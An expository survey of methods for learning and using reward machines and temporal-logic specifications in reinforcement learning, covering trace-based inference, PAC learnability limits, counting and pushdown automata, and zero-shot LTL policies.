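The smallest machine that explains the rewards can be useless to an agent that sees only part of its environment. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), a longer version of a 2019 paper, gives an example with three rooms along a hallway. The agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. "Ate a cookie" is one of the propositions, so a one-state machine explains every reward. But an agent that has just found the blue room empty needs to remember this when it is back in the hallway, and a machine with one state can't store that information.

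They look instead for a machine whose state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the future. Let $h$ be everything the agent has observed and done so far, $o$ its latest observation, $u$ the machine state and $a$ the action it now takes. In a "perfect" machine, the chances of each next observation $o'$ and reward $r$ satisfy

$$\Pr(o', r \mid h, a) = \Pr(o', r \mid o, u, a)$$

If a machine is perfect, the best policy based on its state and the current observation is also the best policy based on the full history. In the cookie example, a perfect machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room and a cookie in the blue room.

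Checking this condition directly would require a model of raw observations, possibly images, for every candidate machine. The search uses a cheaper test on the labels. For each machine state $u$ and label $\sigma$, let $N_{u,\sigma}$ be the set of labels that have come next in the agent's traces. Among machines with at most a given number of states, the search looks for the one that minimises

$$\sum_{i} \sum_{t} \log \left| N_{u_{i,t},\,\sigma_{i,t}} \right|$$

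where $i$ runs over the traces and $t$ over their steps. A machine scores well if its state narrows down what can happen next. A one-state machine allows six labels after "hallway": the hallway again, the orange room, and the green and blue rooms each with or without a cookie. Each such step costs log 6 ≈ 1.79. In the state "cookie in the green room", an empty green room and a cookie in the blue room are both impossible, so four labels remain and the cost falls to log 4 ≈ 1.39.

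The score depends on what is possible, not on how likely it is. In a counterexample from the same paper, a hidden force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up, until the agent presses a button. A good machine would record whether the force is on. But pressing the button changes only how likely each movement is, so recording the press does not improve the score.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared four ways of searching for a reward machine on 120 problems, with between 1,000 and 1,000,000 steps of data and ten minutes for each search. Commercial solvers, which can prove that a solution is the best, did well on small data sets. On large ones, a simple local search did better. It starts from a random machine, repeatedly makes the single change to a transition that improves the score most, and starts again when no change helps. Counting ties, local search found the best machine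 in 85 of the 120 problems, against 60 for the better of the two commercial solvers.

In the reinforcement-learning tests, the agent acted at random for 200,000 steps, fitted a machine with at most ten states and then trained a policy. Whenever it saw a label not in the current $N_{u,\sigma}$, it searched for a better machine, and if it found one, it restarted its policy from scratch. The tests used the cookie task and two others with the same rooms. In one, a sign in the orange room shows which symbol to go to. In the other, the agent has to find two keys, which it can carry only one at a time, and open two doors.

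The main baselines were three standard algorithms (A3C, ACER and PPO), each with an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that learns what to remember from step to step. A fourth baseline used deep Q-learning on the last ten observations. All four also received the output of the labelling function. They did better than random but made little progress on any task. Agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy on the cookie task and came close to one on the symbol task. On the keys task, agents that combined the learned machine with QRM found much better policies than those that used it only as memory. The graphs show the median of 30 runs for the learned machines but the best run for each baseline, so the comparison if anything favours the baselines.

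The results do not show that neural memory fails in general. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) tested five memory networks with and without a bonus for exploring new situations. In a maze with an invisible path, the bonus raised the success rate of an LSTM from 14% to 17% and that of GatedDeltaNet, a newer network, from 17% to 63%. In a task where the agent has to remember an object from near the start, the LSTM performed at chance level (about 50%) without the bonus and gained 48 percentage points with it. The 2021 LSTM baselines had no such bonus, so better exploration or a newer network might have closed part of their gap with learned machines. How much is unknown, because the study did not test learned machines.

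### The smallest machine that explains the rewards

When an agent sees the whole environment state, it only has to remember the history that affects its reward, so the smallest machine that fits the rewards is a sensible target. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, search for this machine while training the policy. The agent starts with a guess at the machine and uses it to train with QRM. If the rewards in a run differ from those the guessed machine would give, the agent stores the run as a counterexample. It then infers the smallest machine that fits all the counterexamples so far and continues training with it.

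Deciding whether some machine with at most $k$ states fits a set of traces is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. One approach translates the question into a logical formula that has a solution exactly when such a machine exists, then uses a SAT solver to look for a solution. The search starts at $k = 1$ and adds one state at a time until the solver succeeds.

For larger problems, Xu and colleagues use a faster method called RPNI, which builds a machine that is too large and merges its states. For the traces "office" and "coffee, office", it starts with four states, one for each beginning of a trace:

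- It can merge the state after "office" with the start state, because no reward conflicts.
- It cannot merge the state after "coffee" with the start state, because *office* would then have to earn both 0 and 1.
- It can merge the state after "coffee, office" with the start state.

This leaves two states. Neither trace contains a second coffee, so RPNI makes that event lead to an extra state with no exit. This transition remains until a counterexample corrects it.

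Xu and colleagues prove that their agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy if it always infers a minimal machine and each run lasts at least $2^{|M|+1}(|A|+1) - 1$ steps, where $|M|$ is the number of environment states and $|A|$ the number of machine states. For an office with 108 cells and a four-state machine, that is about $3 \times 10^{33}$ steps. The theorem does not cover their office experiment, because the runs lasted 1,000 steps and the machines came from RPNI, which does not guarantee a minimal machine.

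The agents still learned well. They learned the office tasks in under 150,000 training steps, while the two baselines, Q-learning with extra memory and a hierarchical method, had reached 60% of the best possible reward after 200,000. They needed 400,000 steps on a Minecraft-like grid, where the baselines had reached 50% after 600,000. The largest gap was in a driving task, where a car must stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection on ordinary roads and not stop at all on priority roads. The car learned an optimal policy within 100,000 steps, while the baselines still earned almost nothing after as many as two million.

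The driving comparison is not entirely fair to Q-learning, whose extra memory was one bit per event, recording whether that event had ever happened. The bit for stopping stays on after the car's first stop, so it cannot show whether the car has already stopped at the current intersection.

### Learning from success and failure

A machine learned from rewards alone can miss a task's safety constraints. Suppose a run ends with reward 0 as soon as the robot breaks a decoration. Every trace that contains *decoration* then ends there with only zero rewards, as an unfinished run might. The smallest machine consistent with these rewards has two states and doesn't change state when a decoration breaks.

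In *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020), the learner also observes whether the task in each trace succeeded, failed for good or is unfinished. Successful traces must end in an accepting state, failed ones in a rejecting state and unfinished ones in neither. The failed trace "coffee, decoration" now requires the automaton to have a transition to the rejecting state.

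Their method, ISA, finds the automaton by inductive logic programming, which searches for a short set of logical rules that accounts for a set of examples. Each rule is the condition on one transition, such as "coffee and not office". A single rule can cover many labels, which helps because the eight events on the office map allow 256 of them. The search begins with a start state, an accepting state and a rejecting state, and it adds a state whenever no automaton of the current size fits the examples. It also skips duplicate automata that differ only in how their states are numbered. For example, four interchangeable states can be numbered in 24 ways.

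As in Xu and colleagues' method, a new search starts only when a run contradicts the current automaton. The table gives results for some of the tasks, with 20 runs per task and a two-hour limit on each search. The last four tasks come from a Minecraft-like grid. Times and trace counts are averages over the runs that finished.

| Task | States in the smallest automaton | Total search time | Traces needed | Runs that timed out |
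|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver coffee | 4 | 0.4 seconds | 9 | 0 |
| Deliver coffee and mail | 6 | 19 seconds | 29 | 0 |
| Visit A, B, C and D | 6 | 163 seconds | 55 | 0 |
| Get gold | 6 | 61 seconds | 31 | 0 |
| Make a bed | 7 | 36 minutes | 37 | 5 |
| Make an axe | 7 | 50 minutes | 47 | 4 |
| Get a gem | 8 | 103 minutes | 117 | 9 |

The tasks of getting gold and making a bed both involve four subgoals, but the automaton for making a bed has one more state and took about 35 times as long to find. The true increase is larger, because the averages exclude runs that timed out. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also made the search easier by ruling out automata with cycles, which excludes tasks that return the agent to an earlier stage, such as an endless patrol.

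Where the search finished, the learned automata worked about as well as handwritten ones. Agents sometimes learned more slowly at first because they started without an automaton. A QRM agent also discards all its Q-values each time it gets a new automaton, whereas a hierarchical agent keeps its policies for subgoals such as "get coffee" and only has to relearn when to use them.

### Asking questions

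All these learners depend on encountering an informative run by chance. L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987, queries a teacher instead. A membership query checks whether a particular trace satisfies the task. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a trace that shows the error.

For the coffee task, the teacher answers "no" to "office" and "yes" to "coffee, office". Since *office* leads to a different answer after *coffee* than at the start, the automaton needs a separate state for each. The teacher also answers "yes" to "coffee, coffee, office", so nothing yet distinguishes one coffee from two, and they share a state. With a teacher who answers both kinds of query, the learner avoids the NP-complete search, because the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest automaton and the length of the counterexamples.

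A reinforcement learner usually has no such teacher. To answer a membership query, it has to produce the trace in its environment, which may take many attempts or be impossible. It can test an automaton only by using it until a run contradicts the automaton. Toro Icarte and colleagues list several ways around these problems. Rens and colleagues (2020) use a known model of the environment, Memarian and colleagues (2020) use expert demonstrations, and Gaon and Brafman (2020) rely on the agent's own exploration.

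Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) use a language model to help answer membership queries and combine its answers with demonstrations. The language model works from a description of the task, so it can add requirements that no reward function contains, but its mistakes can also end up in the automaton.

### Inferring the machine from behaviour

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) infer a reward machine from an expert's behaviour, without access to the machine's rewards or states. Their method is given the environment's dynamics and the probability that the expert takes each action in each position after each history of events. They assume that the expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so every action is possible but better ones are more likely.

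If the expert acts differently in the same position after two histories, the histories must have led to different machine states. At (4,6) in the coffee grid, an expert usually goes left before picking up the coffee and down afterwards, so the two situations need separate states. A SAT solver finds the smallest machine in which every such pair of histories leads to different states. Inverse reinforcement learning then finds rewards for the machine that make the observed behaviour optimal.

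Shehab and colleagues prove that this recovers a machine that leads to the same behaviour as the true one if the learner has data on long enough histories. A sufficient length is the number of environment states times the square of the largest allowed number of machine states. For an expert who patrols A, B, C and D in order on a 4-by-4 grid, this is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. In the experiment, histories of up to six steps were enough. The solver found six machines, all identical to the true one except for the numbering of their states.

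A task with a forbidden step was harder. A robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then b, without passing through d. Success earns 1 at every step from then on, while passing through d earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert acts completely at random and its behaviour is the same in both cases. With up to four states allowed, more than 1,000 machines fitted the data. With a limit of three, the solver found only one machine, apart from differences in how the states were numbered. It was smaller than the true machine because the expert's behaviour can be explained without separate states for success and failure.

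Demonstrations also cannot determine a machine's exact rewards, because potential-based shaping changes the rewards without changing the best policy.

The proof requires the expert's exact action probabilities. Probabilities estimated from a limited number of demonstrations differ by chance even when the machine state is the same, so a learner that assigned different states whenever the estimates differed would add states that do not exist. Shehab and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Their theory also does not cover experts who make mistakes, as people do.

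### Checking a goal against a learned machine

A machine learned from rewards describes the reward someone has already set up, even if it is wrong, so it can help people find mistakes. Suppose a programmer forgets the coffee and writes code that gives a reward of 1 for reaching the office. The learned machine would have a single rewarded transition, labelled *office*, and a reader could see that the coffee was missing.

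The same machine can also result from a correct reward. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues show an office map on which the agent cannot reach the office without passing the coffee machine. The agent never arrives without coffee, so the smallest automaton that fits its traces omits the coffee step. They avoided this by training on 50 random maps. Someone with data from a single building could not tell from the machine alone whether the reward was wrong or the robot had never arrived without coffee. They could find out by starting the robot beyond the coffee machine, sending it to the office and checking the reward.

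A learned machine can also be correct but look unfamiliar. In the driving task, Xu and colleagues' agent learned a machine that differed from the one that defined the reward, although the two agree on every trace the environment can produce. A reader would have to work out which traces are possible to conclude that the differences are harmless. Small machines are easier to interpret, and the four states in the cookie example have obvious meanings. But the search returns only numbered states, so people have to work out what each one means. The experiments above evaluated learned machines by the reward their agents earned or by comparison with a known machine, and did not test whether people could read them.

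Collecting more data will not add a requirement that is missing from the reward and the outcome reports. If the robot receives the same reward whether or not it breaks a vase on the way back, the smallest machine has no state for broken vases. If no proposition detects vases, the machine cannot represent them, even when breaking one changes the reward.

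## What cannot be expressed or reliably learned, 2021–2025

In 2021, Yang and colleagues proved that if an LTL formula can take arbitrarily long to decide, no number of training steps chosen in advance guarantees a near-optimal policy in every environment. This holds even when the specification is complete and the labelling function makes no mistakes. Reward machines also cannot express tasks that require unbounded counting, because they have finitely many states.

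### Why no training budget is always enough

The theorem uses the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning standard. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must return a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. The number of training steps may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but it must not depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know.

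An LTL formula is learnable in this sense exactly when, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. The formula *a* ∧ X *a* qualifies, with H = 2. "Eventually reach" (F *a*) and "always avoid" (G ¬*b*) do not, and neither does the coffee task, because the delivery may come at any time.

The proof uses two environments, each with three states (g, h and q) and two actions. The agent starts in g and has to reach h. In the first environment, action 1 leads from g to h and action 2 leads from g to q, each with probability p. In the second, the two actions swap roles. In both, the agent otherwise stays in g, and it cannot leave h or q.

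In both environments, an agent that keeps choosing the right action reaches h with probability 1. But until the agent first leaves g, its data look the same in both, so the learner can only guess which action is right. Any policy's success probabilities in the two environments add up to 1, so a policy that succeeds 95% of the time in one succeeds 5% of the time in the other.

Suppose p is one in 100 million. The chance that a million tries include at least one exit from g is

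$$1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.01$$

so 99% of the time the learner has to guess. In general, the number of steps N must satisfy

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

For δ = 0.1 and this p, the bound is about 161 million steps. If p is ten times smaller, the bound is ten times larger, even though the environment still has three states and two actions. So for any step budget the learner computes from the numbers of states and actions, there is some p for which that budget is too small.

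The safety condition G ¬q fails on the same pair, as does the patrol formula G F green if g and h are green and q is not. The agent eventually leaves g with probability 1, and the run then satisfies the formula only if it ends in h. Yang and colleagues show how to find suitable labels for every formula that no fixed H decides, although some formulas need chains of states in place of g, h and q. The theorem also covers learners with a simulator that lets them try any action in any state, so better exploration does not help.

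At about the same time, Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications, using one specification as a counterexample. Yang and colleagues point out that this leaves open which individual formulas are learnable, whereas their own theorem settles the question for every LTL formula.

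Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing methods, each pairing one of five reward schemes from the groups of Sadigh, Hahn and Bozkurt with one of three learning algorithms. On the three-state environment, they varied p from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how often each method returned a policy within 0.1 of the best. For the scheme with two discount factors and Q-learning, the success rate climbed towards 1 at every p, but the number of steps needed to reach 90% rose steeply as p fell. The other methods showed the same pattern, as did a second test on a grid where moves often failed. So the methods learn, but without knowing p, nobody can say beforehand how long they will take.

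### Ways to get a guarantee

The simplest remedy is to add a deadline. "Deliver the coffee within 500 steps" is learnable because the first 500 steps always determine whether the agent succeeded. Yang and colleagues give an upper bound on the training steps that grows with the third to fourth power of the deadline. Doubling the deadline therefore multiplies the bound by 8 to 16, and the larger automaton that a longer deadline requires raises it further.

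A deadline also changes the task. In the three-state environment with p at one in 100 million, the best policy has only a 0.001% chance of reaching h within 1,000 steps. A policy that always picks the wrong action is therefore within 0.01 of the best, so a learner can meet the guarantee without finding out which action is right.

Discounted objectives are learnable for a similar reason. In their 2023 paper, Yang and colleagues prove that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous, meaning that for every ε there is an H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. The coffee machine gives a reward of 1 at most once, so at γ = 0.99 anything after the first 459 steps can change the return by at most 0.01. At γ = 0.9999, the figure is about 46,000 steps. No such H exists for F h, because two runs can agree for any number of steps before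 one reaches h and the other never does.

If a program can also approximate the score to any accuracy, the objective is "computable", and the learner can work out H and find a near-optimal policy with finite computation. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Discounted reward machines meet it, and so does the scheme with two discount factors if both factors stay fixed. Yang and colleagues say the same proof strategy works for the other LDBA reward schemes.

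This result drops the requirement that the number of steps be polynomial. The general proof treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state. For an office with 108 positions and four actions, and H = 459, that is about $10^{1210}$ histories. A reward machine makes this unnecessary because its state already summarises the history. The guarantee also applies only to the discounted score. In the three-state environment at γ = 0.99, the right action is worth about 0.000001 and the wrong one 0, so a policy that never reaches h can again be near-optimal.

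*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) lists several other methods that keep the original formula but assume something about the environment. Fu and Topcu (2014) assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible, which would reveal the right action in the three-state environment before the first try. Brázdil and colleagues (2014) assume that the learner knows the smallest transition probability above zero. If that were 0.01, an action that can leave g would do so at least once in about 300 tries with 95% probability. Someone has to supply this knowledge, and the guarantee no longer holds if they overestimate the smallest probability.

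Ashok and colleagues (2019) instead let the learner run for a set time and then report how far its policy might be from the best one. The reported gap can be 1, which gives no information about the policy.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, study agents that run continuously and never return to a starting position. (Omega-regular objectives are those that a Büchi automaton can express, including all of LTL.) Their agent maximises its average reward per step with a variant of Q-learning that has no discount factor:

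$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r - \bar r + \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $\bar r$ is a running estimate of the best achievable average reward. Convergence requires the environment to be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, or to satisfy a slightly weaker condition. An automaton can break this condition by adding a dead state, so Kazemi and colleagues construct reward machines that preserve it.

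The method accepts only "absolute liveness" specifications, which no finite beginning of a run can violate. G F green and F G green qualify, but "never break a decoration" does not. A designer could weaken the last one to "from some point on, never break another one", but then earlier breakages would not count. The assumption of a communicating environment also rules out the three-state example, because the agent can't leave q. The method guarantees only that the learner eventually converges, with no limit on how long that takes. In the experiments, it reliably found optimal policies without resets, including on problems where earlier methods failed.

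Learning often works without any of these guarantees because the theorem is about the worst case. If a floor makes a robot slip 10% of the time, 30 tries have a 96% chance of including at least one slip. In a simulator, a model checker can also verify the finished policy, as Hahn and colleagues did. A hazard that occurs once in 100 million steps may not matter much for a single robot that takes a million steps in its lifetime, since its chance of failure is about 1%. But in a fleet of 1,000 such robots, about ten would fail, and a million steps of training would probably not have revealed the hazard.

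### Tasks that need a counter

Suppose a cell shows the letter A for a random number of visits and then changes to B. The agent has to keep visiting it until B appears, then visit another cell, C, exactly as many times as it saw A.

No reward machine can express this task. A machine with five states, for example, must reach the same state for at least two different counts of A's between one and six. If those counts are two and four, and the agent then sees B and visits C twice, the machine must give the same rewards in both cases, although the agent has finished the task only in the first. The same argument works for any finite number of states. It also applies to temporal logics that compile into finite automata. These logics can express only "regular languages", the sets of traces that such automata recognise.

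Bester, Rosman and colleagues (2023), in *Counting Reward Automata*, add counters to the machine. Each transition can check whether a counter is zero and can add a fixed amount to it or subtract one from it. The letter task needs one counter and two non-terminal states, $u_0$ for counting up and $u_1$ for counting down:

| Event | Machine state afterwards | Counter afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | $u_0$ | 1 |
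| A | $u_0$ | 2 |
| B | $u_1$ | 2 |
| C | $u_1$ | 1 |
| C | *done*, with a reward of 1 | 0 |

The agent needs the counter value to choose its actions, so its problem is large even though the machine is small. If runs last at most 100 steps and a counter rises by at most one per step, each counter multiplies the number of product states by about 100. Counterfactual updates must then cover every combination of machine state and counter value, about 200 per step for the letter task. Bester and colleagues suggest storing the counter values seen so far and updating only those.

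If runs have a maximum length, an ordinary reward machine could also handle the task by using a separate state for each count. The practical benefit of counters is therefore a shorter description that works for every count. In another of the paper's tasks, an office robot collects a random amount of mail, makes one coffee for each item and delivers everything. A machine with two counters needs three non-terminal states, however much mail there is. The equivalent ordinary reward machine grows with the maximum amount of mail, and the researchers needed complex algorithms to generate it.

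The agent with a counting machine also learned faster than agents with ordinary reward machines on a version of the letter task, over 40 trials. Part of this advantage came from describing every count with one machine, since the other agents had to learn separately for each count.

In theory, two counters are enough to express any task that a computer program could check, but that does not make every such task practical.

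### Retracing a path with a stack

An agent enters a maze, finds a treasure and must leave by the same path in reverse. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* adds a stack to the reward machine to record the path. A stack is a list in which the machine can read, add or remove only the top item. Each move on the way in adds its direction to the stack. On the way out, the agent must move opposite to the direction on top, which the machine then removes.

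| Move | Stack afterwards, top item first |
|---|---|
| Up | up |
| Right | right, up |
| Right, to the treasure | right, right, up |
| Left | right, up |
| Left | up |
| Down, to the exit | empty |

If the agent's state includes the whole stack, the number of possible stacks grows exponentially with path length, reaching 1,398,101 for paths of up to ten moves. But the agent only needs the top item to choose its next move on the way out, which leaves five cases (four directions and an empty stack). The paper calls a policy that sees only the top k items a "top-k policy".

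A counter can also store the path, as a base-4 number with one digit per move. The number grows exponentially with the length of the path, and each transition can only add a constant, so updating it takes exponentially many operations.

In the experiments, agents that saw only the top item of the stack learned the task in 5×5, 10×10 and 20×20 mazes. Agents that saw the whole stack succeeded only in the smallest maze, as did a Q-learning agent with a counting machine. With counterfactual updates, the counting agent did not succeed in any maze. Runs had a time limit, and the researchers believe updating the counters used most of it.

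Hiding everything below the top k items of the stack is safe only if the hidden items would not change the best action. The paper proposes testing this by solving the problem with the full stack, up to some maximum length, and checking that all situations with the same top k items have the same value and the same best actions. This requires a model of the environment and means solving the large problem that the top-k policy was supposed to avoid. The test is also stricter than necessary. In the maze, a long way back is worth less than a short one when γ is below 1, so the values differ even though the top item always determines the right move.

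A stack can express more than one counter but less than two. It cannot express the mail-and-coffee task, for example, which needs two separate counts.

### Rules about all objects of a kind

An ordinary reward machine can express some tasks only with a very large number of states. In the task "visit all the yellow checkpoints, then go to the goal", the agent may visit the checkpoints in any order, so the machine needs a state for every combination of visited and unvisited checkpoints. For six checkpoints, that is 64 states.

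*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) labels transitions with first-order logic, which can refer to all objects with some property or to any one of them. A first-order reward machine needs only one state for the yellow checkpoints, with an exit labelled "all yellow". To tell when the condition is met, the machine keeps a list of everything the agent has observed since entering that state.

The right action now depends on history that the machine state does not record, which is the same problem as at the start of the coffee example. Ardon and colleagues therefore add a yes-or-no indicator for each yellow checkpoint to the agent's state. Six indicators have 64 combinations, so the agent's problem is as large as before.

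However, the smaller machine is easier to learn from traces. Ardon and colleagues extended the inductive logic programming method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues to first-order machines and compared the two methods on a grid of coloured checkpoints. With two yellow checkpoints, both methods found a correct machine, but agents using the first-order one learned the task considerably faster. When the task was to avoid lava and visit any green checkpoint except one, the two machines had the same number of states and the agents performed about equally well. Only the first-order method learned the hardest task, which was to visit any blue checkpoint, all the yellow ones, checkpoint 7 and then the goal. The older method ran out of time.

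A first-order machine also applies when the number of objects changes. Ardon and colleagues took the machine for a grid with two yellow checkpoints and reused it in grids with four and six. They trained a separate policy for each machine state, so they could keep the policy for walking to the goal and retrain only the one for visiting the checkpoints, which was much faster than starting again.

### Specifications that fix too much order

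A reward machine can also be too strict. Suppose a robot needs wood and iron to build a bridge at a factory, and the designer writes "get wood, get iron, use the factory". If the iron is 2 steps along a corridor from the robot, the wood 8 and the factory 10, this order takes 22 steps, while getting the iron first takes 10. Even a learner that follows the machine optimally will take the long route, because the machine gives no reward for the short one.

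*Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) automatically generates a reward machine from a planning model, which lists the high-level actions with their requirements and effects. The algorithm finds every partial-order plan for the goal, that is, every set of actions that achieves it, ordered only where necessary. In the paper's example, the robot can build an iron bridge from wood and iron at the factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. The resulting machine allows either bridge and lets the robot collect the materials in any order.

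"Maximally Permissive Reward Machines" proves that the best policy for a reward machine built from all partial-order plans for a goal earns at least as much as the best policy for a machine built from any single plan. If the planning model captures everything relevant to the goal, the best policy for the permissive machine is also optimal for the task itself. In three tasks on a Minecraft-like grid, agents with the permissive machine earned more than agents with a machine based on one plan.

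Someone has to write the planning model, and the reward machine will lack any method of reaching the goal that the model omits. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of high-level actions, though Varricchione and colleagues expect that number to be small in practice.

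## One policy for many specifications, 2021–2026

The methods described so far train a policy for one task or a fixed list of tasks. If the task changes even slightly, such as when a warehouse robot has to collect different items, the robot needs retraining. Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* and review the alternative, a single policy that takes the task as an input. Researchers call such a policy "zero-shot" if it can carry out a new formula or automaton without further training.

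A policy trained on the product cannot do this, because its only information about the task is the number of the current machine state. State 1 may mean "has coffee" in one automaton and "has visited A and B" in another. A general policy needs a description of the machine state that has the same meaning in every task.

### Rewriting the formula

Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, use the formula itself as the description. After each step, a procedure called progression rewrites the formula into what remains to be done, as Thiébaux and colleagues' planner did. A proposition becomes true or false depending on the current label, X φ becomes φ, and "until" follows the rule

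$$\text{prog}(\varphi \,\mathrm{U}\, \psi) = \text{prog}(\psi) \lor \big(\text{prog}(\varphi) \land (\varphi \,\mathrm{U}\, \psi)\big)$$

To satisfy φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"), the agent must either achieve ψ now, or satisfy φ now and carry the whole formula over to the next step. For example, F (coffee ∧ X F office) stays the same until the robot picks up coffee, then becomes F office, and becomes true when the robot reaches the office. The run ends when the formula becomes true or false, with a reward of 1 for true and −1 for false.

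The agent's state combines the environment state with the remaining formula. Vaezipoor and colleagues prove that the best policy that sees only this pair earns as much reward as the best policy that sees the full history. A graph neural network passes information along the branches of the remaining formula's syntax tree and turns the formula into a list of numbers for the policy network. Each training run uses a formula drawn at random from a set of up to about $10^{39}$ tasks.

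LTL2Action cannot learn endless tasks such as G F green because progression never turns them into true or false, so the agent never receives a reward.

### One subgoal at a time

In 2020, León and colleagues used a simpler design in which a planner picks the next proposition to make true, so the policy only has to learn to reach one proposition at a time. The resulting policies are "myopic" because they ignore what comes after the current subgoal.

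Vaezipoor and colleagues show how a myopic policy, which considers only the next subgoal, can fail in an example with two rooms whose doors lock behind the agent. One room has a blue and a red square, and the other has a blue and a green square. The task is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green", with equal probability. The first subgoal is the same in both tasks, so the myopic policy enters the wrong room and fails in half of the runs. An agent with the whole formula can choose the right room. In their experiments, the myopic policy did not cope better with new formulas either, even though it has less to learn.

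*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) introduces future-dependent options as a compromise. The agent still has a separate policy for each subgoal, but each policy also receives the list of subgoals still to come. Training starts with single subgoals and moves to longer sequences as the success rate rises. According to Abate and colleagues, the approach covers only a small part of LTL.

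### Sequences to reach and avoid

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) extended zero-shot execution to endless tasks by using LDBAs. A search from the current automaton state finds every path to an accepting cycle, which is a loop through at least one accepting state. Each step of a path gives two lists of assignments (sets of true propositions). The agent must reach an assignment on the first list, which moves the automaton along the path, and avoid those on the second, which would move it elsewhere.

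The policy trains on random sequences of such lists, without needing LTL formulas. The agent also learns a value function, which estimates how well the policy can carry out a given sequence from the agent's current position. When it receives a new formula, the agent builds the automaton, finds the paths and follows the one with the highest value. For (F green ∨ F yellow) ∧ G ¬blue, one path goes through green and one through yellow. If a blue zone blocks the way to green, the yellow path should have the higher value.

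Jackermeier and Abate discount every time step, so their agent may accept a slightly lower chance of success to finish sooner. They also describe a different discounting scheme for users who care only about the probability of satisfying the specification.

### Embedding a whole automaton

In *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2024) encode the automaton directly instead of searching for paths. A graph neural network turns the automaton's states and transitions into an embedding, a list of numbers that the policy receives as its goal. The task can also be several automata that the agent must satisfy together. Keeping them separate makes the input smaller, because three automata with four states each have 12 states in total, while a single combined automaton could need up to 64.

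Every path through a deterministic finite automaton is a series of reach-avoid tasks, so Yalcinkaya and colleagues pre-train the network on automata derived from such series. Their follow-up, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), keeps the embeddings frozen while training the policy. It proves that the embeddings are correct and that policies for finite automata are PAC-learnable. Yang and colleagues showed that no learner can provide a PAC guarantee for the probability of satisfying "eventually reach", so the follow-up's guarantee must concern a different objective, such as discounted reward, or rest on extra assumptions.

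### A formula for each step

DeepLTL's lists of assignments become long when many propositions can be true at once. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* presents StructLTL, which finds paths the same way but replaces each list with a short formula.

In one version of the coffee task, the robot may bring either coffee or mail to the office and must not break a decoration on the way. The automaton has the same four states as before, except that either item leads from $u_0$ to $u_1$. The search finds one path, from $u_0$ through $u_1$ to *done*, where the automaton stays and keeps accepting.

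Four propositions give 16 possible assignments. From $u_0$, six of them lead to $u_1$: those with coffee, mail or both, and no decoration. The eight with a decoration lead to *failed*, and the other two change nothing. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard tool from circuit design, finds the shortest formula for each group. The six become (coffee ∧ ¬decoration) ∨ (mail ∧ ¬decoration), and the eight become "decoration". StructLTL then splits the "or" into two sequences:

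| Sequence | First step: make true | Second step: make true | Keep false throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | coffee ∧ ¬decoration | office ∧ ¬decoration | decoration |
| Mail | mail ∧ ¬decoration | office ∧ ¬decoration | decoration |

If the value function gives 0.9 for the coffee sequence and 0.7 for the mail sequence, the agent goes for coffee. Once the agent has the coffee, the automaton moves to $u_1$, and the agent finds the remaining sequences from there, in this case only "office". For endless tasks, a special symbol in the sequence stands for the LDBA's "commit" jump.

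The "keep false" formula covers only moves to a dead end or back to an earlier state on the path, because ruling out every other move would be too strict. The minimisation also ignores assignments that can never occur. If no cell has both coffee and a decoration, for example, the first formula shrinks to "coffee". This requires the designer to know which propositions can be true together.

The policy network learns a vector for each proposition and a transformation for "not". It adds up the vectors within each "and" group and passes the sum through a small network, then does the same for the groups joined by "or". A policy that has learned "crate" and "region A" separately can therefore partly interpret "crate ∧ region A" the first time it encounters it. An attention mechanism then adjusts the encoding of the current step using the later ones, giving less weight to distant steps. With two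 coffee machines, this lets the robot learn to pick the one better placed for reaching the office, which the "get coffee" option in HRM could not do.

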